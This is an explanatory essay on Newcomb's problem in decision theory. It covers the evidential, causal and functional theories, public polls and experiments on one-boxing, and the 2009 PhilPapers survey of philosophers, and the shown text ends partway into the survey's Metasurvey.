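# What philosophers' survey answers on Newcomb's problem can tell us about credences in decision theories

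## Newcomb's problem and the theories it divides, from 1969

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both. You know all this, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box.

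Philosophers have argued over the answer since 1969, because the leading theories of rational choice disagree about it. David Bourget and David Chalmers included the problem in the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020, and both times more respondents favoured two-boxing than one-boxing. Anyone unsure which theory to believe might therefore ask how far to move towards the more popular answer. That depends on what the theories are and why half a century of argument has not settled the matter.

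William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a party in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The *Journal of Philosophy* called what followed "Newcombmania".

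Nozick's version differs a little from the one most people now use. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note that both of his boxes were opaque, and that he asked readers to have "enormous confidence" in the predictor without giving a percentage. He also closed a loophole by stipulating that the predictor leaves the million out if it foresees that you will let a coin toss decide.

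Nozick put the problem to friends and students. He wrote that almost all of them found the answer perfectly obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was, and each camp thought the other was "just being silly". Spencer quotes the passage in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title. Nozick gave no figures, so this is his impression of the people he asked.

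### Two ways of doing the sum

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take one box, and 99% of the time about people who take both. Suppose too that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last.

Both main theories use credences, which are degrees of belief written as numbers between 0 and 1. If you think rain is as likely as not, your credence in rain is 0.5. Under both theories, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by a credence, add up the products for each act, and choose the act with the highest total. The theories differ over which credence to use.

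According to evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, you should choose the act that, as news, gives the highest expected value. So you ask how confident you would be of finding the million on learning that you had taken one box, and how confident on learning that you had taken both:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

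One-boxing wins easily, and it would still win with a far less accurate predictor. David Lewis pointed out in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxing comes out ahead exactly when your credence that the million is in the box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because the thousand is a thousandth of the million. If the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. Many readers of *Scientific American* had already worked out that threshold in letters to the columnist Martin Gardner, and Nozick discussed their reasoning in a guest reply that makes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

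According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The best-known early formula comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. As Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, they use the probability of the counterfactual *if I were to do this, that would result*, rather than the probability of the outcome given that you act. To get an act's expected utility, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by your credence in the corresponding counterfactual, then add up the results.

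In Newcomb's problem the million is already there or already absent, and it would stay where it is whichever way you chose. Your credence that it is there, call it *p*, is therefore the same number in both lines:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for any value of *p*, so you can favor it without knowing *p* or doubting the predictor. Nozick stressed this because many of Gardner's correspondents thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. The typical two-boxer fully expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is the best choice.

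### The dominance argument

The case for two boxes does not really need the sum. The four possible results are enough:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it does better in every state of the world, and choosing a dominated act looks like a clear mistake.

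Dominance reasoning sometimes goes wrong, though. A student might argue that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in either case she would have had a nicer week without revising, and that she should therefore not revise. But whether she revises has a bearing on whether she passes. The dominance principle therefore needs a restriction, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about which one. Many of Gardner's correspondents proposed that dominance applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that learning what you did would not change anyone's estimate of which state obtains. The argument for taking both boxes then fails, because learning that you took both tells us a lot about what is in the opaque one.

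Nozick had stated that restriction himself in 1969 and then rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful hereditary disease that any child of his will have, and T did not carry the gene. The gene also inclines people towards the scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer graduate school whether or not he is going to die young. Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because baseball players are less likely to be sons of S. The man's choice is evidence about who his father is, but it doesn't affect who his father is. Nozick concluded that whether the dominance principle applies depends on whether the acts affect the states, not on whether the two are merely correlated.

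If EDT did recommend that the man play baseball, that would be a serious objection to it. Its defenders can respond with what is usually called the tickle defence, one of the stock replies listed in *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020). The man can presumably feel his own attraction to scholarship. Once he has taken that feeling into account, his choice gives no further evidence about the gene, and EDT allows him to go to graduate school. Nozick had already noticed that the man's preference for the academic life ought to be as good a sign of the gene as his choosing it, so the example does not quite work as it stands. But the defence creates a problem for one-boxers. If you could also sense in yourself whatever the predictor picked up on, your choice would give no further evidence about the million, and EDT would favour taking both boxes. This is why EDT only *normally* favours taking one.

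Nozick also warned against relying too heavily on such parallels. A clear case that resembles an unclear one does not settle it, because whatever makes the first case clear might also be a reason to decide the two differently. He thought that anyone who offers the parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem feels harder, and he applied the same standard to one-boxers who said the situation was equivalent to one in which you move first and in the open.

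### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a blunter argument. People who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. One-boxers ask why, if taking both is rational, the people who do it end up so much poorer. Lewis, a two-boxer, phrased this taunt as "Why ain'cha rich?" and used it as the title of his paper.

He replied that two-boxers never had the chance of a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so taking only that box would have left them with nothing. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will do well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects this reply, restates it as the claim that the predictor is offering a bribe. Gibbard and Harper's conclusion certainly holds in some cases. *Desirable Dispositions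 and Rational Actions*, a blog post critical of Yudkowsky, describes one in which someone rewards you whenever you sincerely believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. You would profit from being that gullible, but the arguments would still be fallacious.

Lewis asked whether one-boxers had to accept the moral too. If they did, everyone could agree that wealth proves nothing here, which would help his side a great deal. He concluded, with regret, that they did not. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational *by EDT's standard*. If that choice is one-boxing, only one-boxers can expect the million, so EDT favours one-boxing. If it is two-boxing, only two-boxers can expect the million, so EDT favours two-boxing. If the two acts tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million,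 but then two-boxing is better by $1,000 and the acts do not tie. Each supposition contradicts itself. Nobody can announce a large reward for the choice that EDT condemns, because the announcement would make EDT recommend it. A one-boxer can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could ever make rational people poorer in a way that they saw coming, a result Lewis called a "standoff".

Later writers have tried to break it by asking which comparisons are fair. Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, has a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, argue this out over coffee. Chloe's first complaint is that Erica simply had more money in front of her. Erica answers that they faced the same choice in every respect that matters, since they had the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, and that over many repetitions people who choose her way do better. Chloe replies that this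 compares Erica's good run of boxes with her own bad one, and that the fair test is how each act would do on the *same* run. Gallow's figures are a little unusual ($10,000 in the transparent box and a 90% predictor), but the disagreement is easy to see in the standard ones:

| Average winnings | Take one | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| On the boxes that one-boxers face (million there 99% of the time) | $990,000 | $991,000 |
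| On the boxes that two-boxers face (million there 1% of the time) | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Erica compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. Chloe compares the payoffs within each row, where two-boxing always yields $1,000 more. Both calculate correctly, so we couldn't learn which comparison measures rationality from any record of past winnings, however long.

Arif Ahmed, who edited the 2018 collection, replies on behalf of one-boxers. He grants that a fair comparison should equalise people's opportunities, but he denies that opportunities depend on what your act would cause. He counts something as an opportunity for you if your confidence in it varies with what you currently intend to do. Everyone who faces Newcomb's problem has the same opportunities in that sense, and one-boxers come out richer on average. Spencer's objection, which seems strong, is that you could improve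 someone's opportunities in Ahmed's sense just by deluding them. Convincing poor people that hard work will make them rich does not give them a chance of becoming rich if they have none.

Yet Spencer also describes a case, adapted from his work with Ian Wells, in which the taunt is a much stronger objection to CDT. One of two opaque boxes, A and B, holds $100, and an envelope holds $40. If the predictor foresaw you taking A, it put the money in B, and if it foresaw you taking B, it put the money in A. If it foresaw you taking the envelope, it tossed a coin to choose the box. Someone who thinks A and B equally likely to hold the money values each at $50, so CDT permits her to take either box but not the envelope. People who take a box almost always get nothing, while people who take the envelope always get $40. Spencer argues that the opportunities here are equal both in Ahmed's sense and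 in the two-boxers' own, so the excuse that worked for Lewis is not available. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, has tried to answer cases of this kind. They matter for interpreting survey answers because a philosopher can be quite sure about taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still doubt that CDT is the right general theory.

### Functional decision theory

A third theory came from work on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky developed an early version, timeless decision theory, and in 2017 he and Nate Soares presented its successor, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs it or predicts it. The Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem* gives the rule for the wider family of such theories: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm."

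The predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast by somehow working out what your decision procedure would output. If that output is "one box", it appears in both your action today and the prediction yesterday. The expected values under FDT are therefore the same as under EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, though the reasoning is different. In Nozick's paternity case, the gene does not run or predict the man's decision procedure, so FDT recommends graduate school without relying on the tickle defence. EDT and FDT also disagree when both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. EDT then favours taking both, since your choice no longer gives you evidence about what the boxes contain, while FDT still favours taking one.

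Many people find that last verdict incredible. It looks less strange if one thinks that rationality belongs primarily to dispositions, meaning standing tendencies to choose in a certain way, and only derivatively to single acts. Two contributors to Ahmed's collection explore that view. Most of the others keep to the orthodox view that two-boxing is the rational act, even though being disposed to one-box might well be more profitable.

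### Being unsure which theory is correct

Elga's *Newcomb University* is a short play with a professor from each of the two older camps. The causal theorist keeps sticking his finger into special electrical outlets that scan his brain as he approaches and predict whether he will touch them. If an outlet predicts that he will, it gives him a shock when he does and would give him a slightly worse one if he didn't. If it predicts that he won't, it gives no shock and would play him a pleasant melody if he did. Touching is better either way, so he touches, and he gets a shock every time. The evidential theorist prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor, out of kindness. A predictor gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it predicted that the professor would not shoot today, so shooting now would be strong evidence that the visitor was spared them. When the visitor tries to say what actually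 happened, the professor covers her ears, because knowing would take away her reason to shoot.

The visitor decides that both professors are mad. But apart from the trappings, the professors face the same choice, and almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both act irrationally. Elga concludes that the trappings mislead our intuitions in at least one of the two stories, and that a full defence of either theory would have to explain why the opposite verdict is so tempting.

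A reader who is drawn to both sides can describe her uncertainty with credences. The credences in the sums above were about facts, such as whether the million is in the box. She can also have credences in theories of rational choice, such as 0.6 in CDT, 0.3 in EDT and 0.1 in FDT. She may know exactly how the predictor works and how accurate it is and still not know which choice is rational, and no further fact about the boxes would resolve that uncertainty.

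Credences in the theories make sense only if the two camps really disagree about what is rational. Lewis distinguished two conceptions of rationality, one for each camp, so perhaps the word has two meanings and there is nothing to be uncertain about. But he also wrote that "true rationality" might turn out to be either of these, or even a third sort, and most people who argue about the problem plainly think the other side has got something wrong.

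Such credences could also affect what one does. The post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* points out that even a modest credence in a theory that favours one-boxing might justify doing so, because much more money is at stake if that theory is correct. With the standard figures, one-boxing is better by $979,000 according to EDT, while two-boxing is better by $1,000 according to CDT. But it is hard to say whether a dollar as counted by one theory can be weighed against a dollar as counted by the other.

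Ideally, credences in decision theories would come mainly from the arguments. But if Lewis was right about the standoff, the argument from riches won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share its premises, and people who know all the other arguments still disagree. Newcomers to the problem rely mostly on the feeling that the answer is obvious. Nozick reported that nearly everyone he asked had that feeling, and if there is a correct answer, about half of them were wrong, so the feeling is roughly as reliable as guessing.

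An even split is no evidence about which half is wrong. A lopsided one might be, if the respondents tend to get such questions right and did not all learn their view from the same few teachers. Specialists in decision theory seem the best people to ask on both counts, because they know the paternity case and the dispute over opportunities, and have had time to change their minds. But they may also have entered the field because they already liked one of the answers. And a vote for two boxes is still only a vote about one case. A philosopher can cast it and still take the envelope in Spencer's case.

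## Polls of people outside professional philosophy, 1973 to the present

Nozick's report of an even split was only an impression. Since then, tens of thousands of people outside philosophy have voted on Newcomb's problem, and one-boxing has won nearly every poll. The margins vary so much that no single figure is typical. The polls are still useful as a baseline, because a lean towards two-boxing among specialists is more informative if people who have never studied decision theory lean the other way.

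### Letters and online polls

The earliest large count comes from readers of *Scientific American*. Gardner presented the problem in his column in 1973, and according to Benford (2010), he said his second column about it drew more mail than any other. Slate reports that the letters favored one box by 5 to 2, or about 71%. That is close to the 74% (483 of 652 readers) given in an experimental paper, *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. The paper cites Gardner's 1974 column, but Nozick's reply in that column deals with the first 148 letters, so the total of 652 probably comes from a later tally.

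Gardner's readers had seen an argument for each answer before they wrote in, so their letters partly reflect which argument they found more persuasive. The letters also came only from readers who cared enough to write. Newcomb himself agreed with the majority. Benford, who worked with him, recalls him saying he would just take the one box, and asking "why fight a God-like being?"

LessWrong, the forum on reasoning that Yudkowsky founded, has included the problem in its annual survey. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, then at the Foundational Research Institute, collected every poll on the problem they could find, including two of those surveys. A forum post summarising their work, *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, reports a very large majority for one box in both. In 2013, 92 people (5.6%) said that they did not understand the question or preferred not to answer it. LessWrong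 members are not a neutral sample, since many had presumably read Yudkowsky's case for one-boxing. Some of the other polls in the collection also found big one-box majorities, apparently among similar people. The post's author could not tell whether LessWrong had influenced them or whether such people favour one-boxing anyway.

In 2016 the *Guardian* polled a much wider public. More than 31,000 people voted, 53.5% for one box and 46.5% for two. Yost and Mebius give these figures in *The Obvious Problem That No One Can Agree On*, a video for the YouTube science channel Veritasium that was online by March 2026. Veritasium also polled its own audience and got more than 24,000 responses, two-thirds of them for one box. By June the video was titled "This Paradox Splits Smart People 50/50" (Cannon 2026, *READY, FIRE, AIM*), although Veritasium's viewers had split two to one.

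With this many voters, chance would shift either percentage by less than a point, so the 13-point gap between the two polls must come from who voted or how the question was put. The *Guardian* poll fits the earlier collection's pattern of the largest samples giving the most even results, but the Veritasium poll weakens it. Oesterheld and Treutlein found more broadly that philosophers tend to favour two boxes, while other groups split more evenly and lean towards one. The post's author thought this understated the lean, because the public seemed to favour one box about as strongly as philosophers favoured two.

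### The laboratory versions

Psychologists have tried the problem on smaller groups under more controlled conditions. In MacCrimmon and Larsson's 1979 study, 17 of 19 participants took one box. But it is unclear whether they understood that their choice had no effect on the prediction. If they thought their choice changed what the predictor had already done, taking one box would be rational under CDT too.

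In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) tried to rule out backward causation. They told participants that a computer program had predicted their choices from a database established beforehand. The program was fictitious, but the story left no obvious room for a choice to affect the prediction. Of 40 participants, 26 (65%) still took one box. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 80%.

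Shafir and Tversky saw no grounds for one-boxing once backward causation was ruled out, so they explained the result as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though their choice could affect what is in the box, even though they would deny it if asked. Shafir and Tversky connected this with a wider tendency not to work through each possible situation in turn. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but people were more willing to cooperate when they did not know the other player's move than when they did.

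A one-boxer will say that this explanation assumes the answer, since EDT favours one box even if the choice can't influence what is in the boxes. The 65% figure can't show whether participants reasoned as EDT recommends or half-consciously imagined such an influence.

### Two experiments with opposite results

The fullest study of ordinary people's answers is the pair of experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. The experimenters wanted to know which answer most people give and why some people take both boxes.

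One poll used a bank account instead of boxes. In its scenario, you are on a game show, and the host offers you $1,000, which you can take or refuse. Before the show, a machine predicted your answer, and $1 million went into your account only if it predicted that you would refuse. The machine has made two million predictions without a known mistake, and you can't check your balance before you answer. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it corresponds to two-boxing.

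| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment site | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| US residents recruited | 343 | 320 |
| Left after the checks | 99 | 92 |
| How the machine predicts | Not stated | From information it collected before the show |
| Comprehension questions about the payoffs | Two, on the cases where the machine is right | Four, including cases where it is wrong |
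| One-boxed | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Two-boxed | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |

The experimenters had predicted a one-box majority both times. The 51-point swing is far too large to be chance, and they attribute most of it to the comprehension questions. Shafir and Tversky had also explained where their program got its information and still found a one-box majority, so the added sentence about the machine probably had little effect by itself. But anyone who has to work out what she would get if the machine were *wrong* is likely to notice that her choice can't change whether the money is there. The experimenters suspect that people normally use a rule of thumb that treats any very strong correlation as causal, and that the extra questions stopped participants from using it.

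This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because three things changed at once. The comprehension questions also acted as a filter. In both experiments, about 71% of recruits failed a check and were excluded. Those who remained in Experiment 2 had correctly answered harder questions about the payoffs, and may already have been more likely to two-box before they saw the questions. A one-boxer could also object that the questions directed attention to outcomes that had never occurred in two million trials. Whether this corrects a mistake or introduces one depends on whether one-boxing or two-boxing is the right choice.

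As printed, the list of four questions also repeats the one about taking the $1,000 when the machine predicted a refusal, and omits the one about taking it when the machine predicted that the participant would. This is presumably a typing error. If it isn't, participants weren't prompted to think about the one outcome that makes two-boxing look bad, and that alone might explain some of the swing.

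### Why people take both

James Joyce, who defends CDT, distinguishes an act's value as news from its value as a choice. A two-boxer who accepts this distinction would be delighted to learn that she had taken one box, since she would then almost certainly be rich, but she would still think it was the wrong choice. If ordinary two-boxers reasoned this way, we would expect them to choose both boxes but hope to learn that they had chosen one.

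The experimenters tested this by asking participants to imagine waking up after a night out, briefly unable to remember what they had decided, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Among two-boxers, 9 of 15 in Experiment 1 and 56 of 61 in Experiment 2 preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. Nearly all one-boxers preferred to learn that they had one-boxed (76 of 84 in Experiment 1 and 30 of 31 in Experiment 2). So most ordinary two-boxers seem not to draw Joyce's distinction, and something else leads them to take both boxes. The results may overstate how many fail to draw the distinction, because the question came right after the choice and people like to be consistent. Some participants may also have thought they were being asked whether they stood by their decision.

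The last test concerned future bias, the preference for having good experiences in the future and bad ones in the past. Some philosophers explain this bias by saying that we care less about past pains and pleasures because we can no longer affect them. Two-boxers defend their choice in much the same way, so the experimenters expected them to show more future bias than one-boxers.

Participants read about a patient who has been treated for a fatal genetic disease and must also take a pill within a set period. The pill causes pain in one version and pleasure in the other. The patient wakes up unable to remember whether they have taken it. Participants then say whether, in the patient's place, they would rather learn that they took it in the last six months or that they will take it in the next six, or whether they have no preference.

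Neither experiment found a significant difference in future bias between two-boxers and one-boxers. In Experiment 1, 40.0% of two-boxers and 35.7% of one-boxers were future-biased (*p* = 0.75), and in Experiment 2 the shares were 37.7% and 41.9% (*p* = 0.69). The samples were small enough to miss a real difference of ten or fifteen percentage points, so the results mainly rule out a strong link. Overall future bias was low compared with the 75–80% that some earlier studies found. The experimenters suspect that relief at being cured made people less bothered about the pill. They conclude that a person can care about the past without letting it count in a decision.

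### What a vote can mean

Nobody in the online polls stood to win a million dollars. People in the game-show experiments were paid $1 or $1.50 for taking part, and it is easy to give up an imaginary $1,000. Both the experiments and the Veritasium video also asked people what they would do rather than what is rational. Someone might think that two-boxing is rational and still expect to lose her nerve and take one box. Others have no view about what is rational. Asked why they chose the mystery box, one person in the video said, "I don't know. I guess the supercomputer is right."

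Many people also doubt that such a predictor could exist. After the *Guardian* revived the problem, John Q wrote in *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016) that the natural question is how likely you are ever to meet one. He said that if the chance were as high as 1 in 10, he would cultivate a disposition to take one box. A commenter on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* suggested that most versions of the question amount to asking whether you think you can fool the predictor.

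Doubt about the predictor can't be the whole explanation of two-boxing. As another commenter replied, two-boxing is most common among academic decision theorists, who know that the set-up leaves no way to fool the predictor. Joyce agrees that a causal decision theorist would want to turn herself into a one-boxer beforehand, which would be pointless if the predictor didn't work. EDT also recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so only almost total doubt would change its recommendation. But people answering a poll may not do that calculation, and these polls didn't record their reasons.

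One-box votes are hard to interpret for a different reason. The philosopher Dilip Ninan has argued that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should give at least a little credence to her choice affecting what is in the box. With the standard amounts, CDT itself recommends one-boxing once that credence exceeds 1 in 1,000. The video presenter who calls himself a fervent two-boxer says he would switch if the supercomputer predicted by looking at the future through a tiny wormhole. The video tells viewers not to worry about how the predictor works, and some of them may have imagined something similar. Ninan adds that people lose the urge to act on mere evidence in medical cases with the same structure, which are much like Nozick's paternity case. If he is right, a poll in which two-thirds take one box gives little support to EDT, because many of those voters may be reasoning causally about a box they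 think they can influence.

When people outside philosophy read the problem and answer, one-boxing leads, with between 53.5% and about 90% of the vote. That holds for newspaper readers and paid online workers as well as LessWrong members, so self-selection on one forum can't explain it. The exception is the 92 people in Experiment 2, and such a large result from so few people needs repeating. If repeat studies find the same thing, part of the reason the public and philosophers differ may be that philosophers taught the dominance argument have seen all four outcomes laid out.

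## The 2009 PhilPapers survey

Before 2009, there was little evidence of what professional philosophers thought about Newcomb's problem beyond impressions like Nozick's. In November 2009, Bourget and Chalmers included it among 30 questions in an online survey run through PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing. Nearly half of the respondents did not pick a side, so the size of two-boxing's lead depends on how one counts them.

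### Who took part

Bourget and Chalmers wanted a group they could define in advance, so they invited all 1,972 regular faculty members in 99 departments (Bourget and Chalmers 2014, *What do philosophers believe?*). They chose the 89 PhD-granting departments in English-speaking countries that scored at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of philosophy departments. They added ten that they and their advisers considered about as strong in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. Of the 99 departments, 62 were in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. As Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge, the results are therefore a much better guide to the views of analytic philosophers than to those of philosophers in general. This matters less for Newcomb's problem than for most questions, because nearly all the literature on it is analytic.

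After an invitation and up to two reminders, 931 people completed the survey, a response rate of 47.2%. That is high for an online survey, but it leaves out more than half of the target group. Bourget and Chalmers knew the names and departments of the people who had not replied, so they could estimate which groups were underrepresented. Women replied less often than men (37.7% against 48%), and Canadians less often than Australasians. Correcting for these differences changed the main answers by less than one percentage point. But such corrections cannot show whether non-respondents thought differently about Newcomb's problem from respondents of the same sex and region. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, an early note, acknowledges that the people who replied might be younger, more analytic or more sympathetic to Bourget and Chalmers's views.

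The survey was also open to anyone else, and another 2,295 people took it, including 872 other philosophers with a faculty post or a PhD, 829 graduate students and 217 undergraduates. Most presumably heard about it through an email to PhilPapers users or an announcement on the web, so these groups have the same weakness as the online polls of the public. Bourget and Chalmers therefore concentrated on the invited faculty.

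### What the question left out

The full text of the item was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" It gave no sums of money and did not mention a predictor. Respondents could accept or lean toward either answer. They could also choose one of nine other responses, such as "accept both", "there is no fact of the matter", "insufficiently familiar with the issue" and "agnostic/undecided", or skip the question.

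Most of the 30 questions were just as short. Bourget and Chalmers thought longer descriptions would require more arbitrary choices and introduce new ambiguities. They also expected people to report the results with short labels anyway, so using the same labels in the questions seemed less misleading.

The short wording of the Newcomb question has two consequences. It restricts the vote to people who already knew the story, whereas newspaper readers and experimental participants had just read it. It also leaves open whether the question is what you *would* do or what it is *rational* to do. Unlike the Newcomb question, the survey's trolley question, about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, included a sketch of the situation in brackets and asked what one "ought" to do. Most philosophers probably took the Newcomb question to be about rationality, since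 that is what they argue about.

### The result and its three denominators

Two boxes won by 292 votes to 198. The other 441 respondents chose neither. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* gives these totals, and the percentages in the 2014 paper are precise enough to work out the rest:

| Answer | Respondents | Share of 931 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept two boxes | 191 | 20.5% |
| Lean toward two boxes | 101 | 10.8% |
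| Accept one box | 109 | 11.7% |
| Lean toward one box | 89 | 9.6% |
| Insufficiently familiar with the issue | 219 | 23.5% |
| Agnostic or undecided | 124 | 13.3% |
| Skipped the question | 44 | 4.7% |
| Question too unclear to answer | 19 | 2.0% |
| Any other response | 35 | 3.8% |

Nearly a quarter of the faculty in leading departments said they did not know Newcomb's problem well enough to answer, and they accounted for half of the "other" answers. Only one of the 30 questions had a higher share of such responses, a technical one about the nature of time, at 30.8%. Philosophers are therefore not uniformly expert on Newcomb's problem.

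The undecided respondents presumably knew the problem but could not settle on an answer. They made up 13.3% of the total, the highest share for any of the 30 questions. Only 2% of respondents called the question too unclear, and fewer than 2% said that there was no fact of the matter. If many philosophers had thought that the two camps merely meant different things by "rational", more of them would probably have chosen one of those responses. The result therefore gives some support to treating the dispute as a real one, about which a person can have credences.

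How large the lead looks depends on which of these people one counts:

| Who is counted | Number | Two boxes | One box | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 931 | 31.4% | 21.3% | 10 points |
| All except those who skipped or were insufficiently familiar | 668 | 43.7% | 29.6% | 14 points |
| Only those who picked a side | 490 | 59.6% | 40.4% | 19 points |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows how common each view is in the profession. The last shows how philosophers who took a side divide, and it is the source of the often-quoted 60 to 40 split. The middle row seems best for learning from philosophers' judgement. It excludes people who have never studied the problem, who provide no evidence about its answer, but includes those who studied it and remain undecided. The arguments did not persuade them, and leaving them out makes the profession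 look more confident than it was.

Two-boxing's lead is too large to be due to chance in who replied, assuming one-boxers were as likely as two-boxers to take part. Bourget and Chalmers give a 95% margin of error of 1.2 percentage points for the two-boxing share and 1.0 for the one-boxing share. These margins look too narrow. The textbook formula gives about 3 points for a sample of this size, or about 2 after adjusting for the nearly half of the target group who replied. Two-boxing is still clearly ahead with these wider margins.

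About 65% of two-boxers accepted their answer outright instead of leaning toward it, compared with 55% of one-boxers. If we count only outright acceptances, the split becomes 64 to 36 in favor of two-boxing.

The survey gives little evidence that these votes follow from a broader outlook, such as a general sympathy with science. Bourget and Chalmers list the 50 strongest correlations between philosophical views, the weakest of which is about 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. None of them involves Newcomb's problem, so knowing a philosopher's views on God, free will or the mind would not help much in guessing how many boxes she takes. They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to go together. Two-boxing fell in the last of seven groups, alongside support for classical logic and for the view that the standards for knowing something do not shift with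 context. Bourget and Chalmers said it was unclear what this group captured, and its make-up varied with the method they used.

### Specialists and students

Thirty-one of the 931 faculty respondents named decision theory as an area of specialisation. Respondents could name up to six areas, so decision theory was not necessarily their main one. Thirteen of the 31 accepted two boxes and six leaned that way. Seven accepted one box and one leaned toward it. Two were undecided, and two gave some other response.

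| Group | Two boxes | One box | "Other" answers | Two-boxing among those who picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (217) | 35 (16.1%) | 40 (18.4%) | 142 (65.4%) | 46.7% |
| Invited faculty (931) | 292 (31.4%) | 198 (21.3%) | 441 (47.4%) | 59.6% |
| Specialists among the faculty (31) | 19 (61.3%) | 8 (25.8%) | 4 (12.9%) | 70.4% |

In the survey, 61.3% of specialists in decision theory chose two boxes, against 31.4% of the faculty as a whole. A December 2009 post on the PhilPapers discussion forum put decision theory among the areas with the largest gaps between specialists and the whole faculty, after the philosophy of religion. But most of this gap exists because specialists nearly always had an opinion. They were also more likely than other philosophers to choose one box. When Bourget and Chalmers removed the "other" answers, two boxes accounted for 70.4% of the specialists'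 remaining answers and about 59% of everyone else's. That 11-point difference is the smallest of the 16 they list as larger than average. The largest, on the existence of God, is 66 points.

Even the 11-point difference is uncertain, because the survey included so few specialists. Of the 27 who picked a side, 19 took both boxes. If they had divided in the same way as their colleagues, about 16 would have, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. Based on 27 answers, the true share of two-boxers among specialists of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about 85%. The 2009 data are therefore consistent with either a strong specialist effect or none.

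The specialists favored two-boxing more than the public does. Among people outside philosophy, one-boxing usually gets well over half of the vote, so a random sample of 27 of them would be unlikely to include 19 two-boxers, as the specialists did. We cannot tell from the survey whether this difference is specific to decision theorists or shared by professional philosophers in general.

The specialists were not close to agreement either. Eight of them, more than a quarter, took one box, and seven of those accepted that answer outright. The 2009 survey therefore does not show that experts had rejected one-boxing.

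Among the undergraduates, 40 chose one box and 35 chose two, a nearly even split. Nearly two-thirds gave "other" answers. The forum post does not cover them, but another post there reports that graduate students also favoured one-boxing. People may move towards two-boxing as they learn more, which would explain the pattern from students to faculty to specialists. But Bourget and Chalmers surveyed each person once, so they did not observe anyone changing sides, and the students were volunteers while the faculty came from an invited list. The same pattern would appear if students who liked one-boxing were less likely to become professional philosophers. The debate over why specialists favour two boxes is largely about which of these explanations is right.

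### How well philosophers guessed

As soon as the survey closed, Bourget and Chalmers ran a second one, the Metasurvey, in which they asked people to predict how the invited faculty had answered each of the 30 questions. For Newcomb's problem, respondents estimated what percentage would accept or lean toward two boxes, accept or lean toward one box, or give any other response, including skipping the question (Bourget and Chalmers 2009, *The Philosophical Metasurvey*). The form started with 100% in "other" and zero in the rest, and respondents adjusted the percentages from there.

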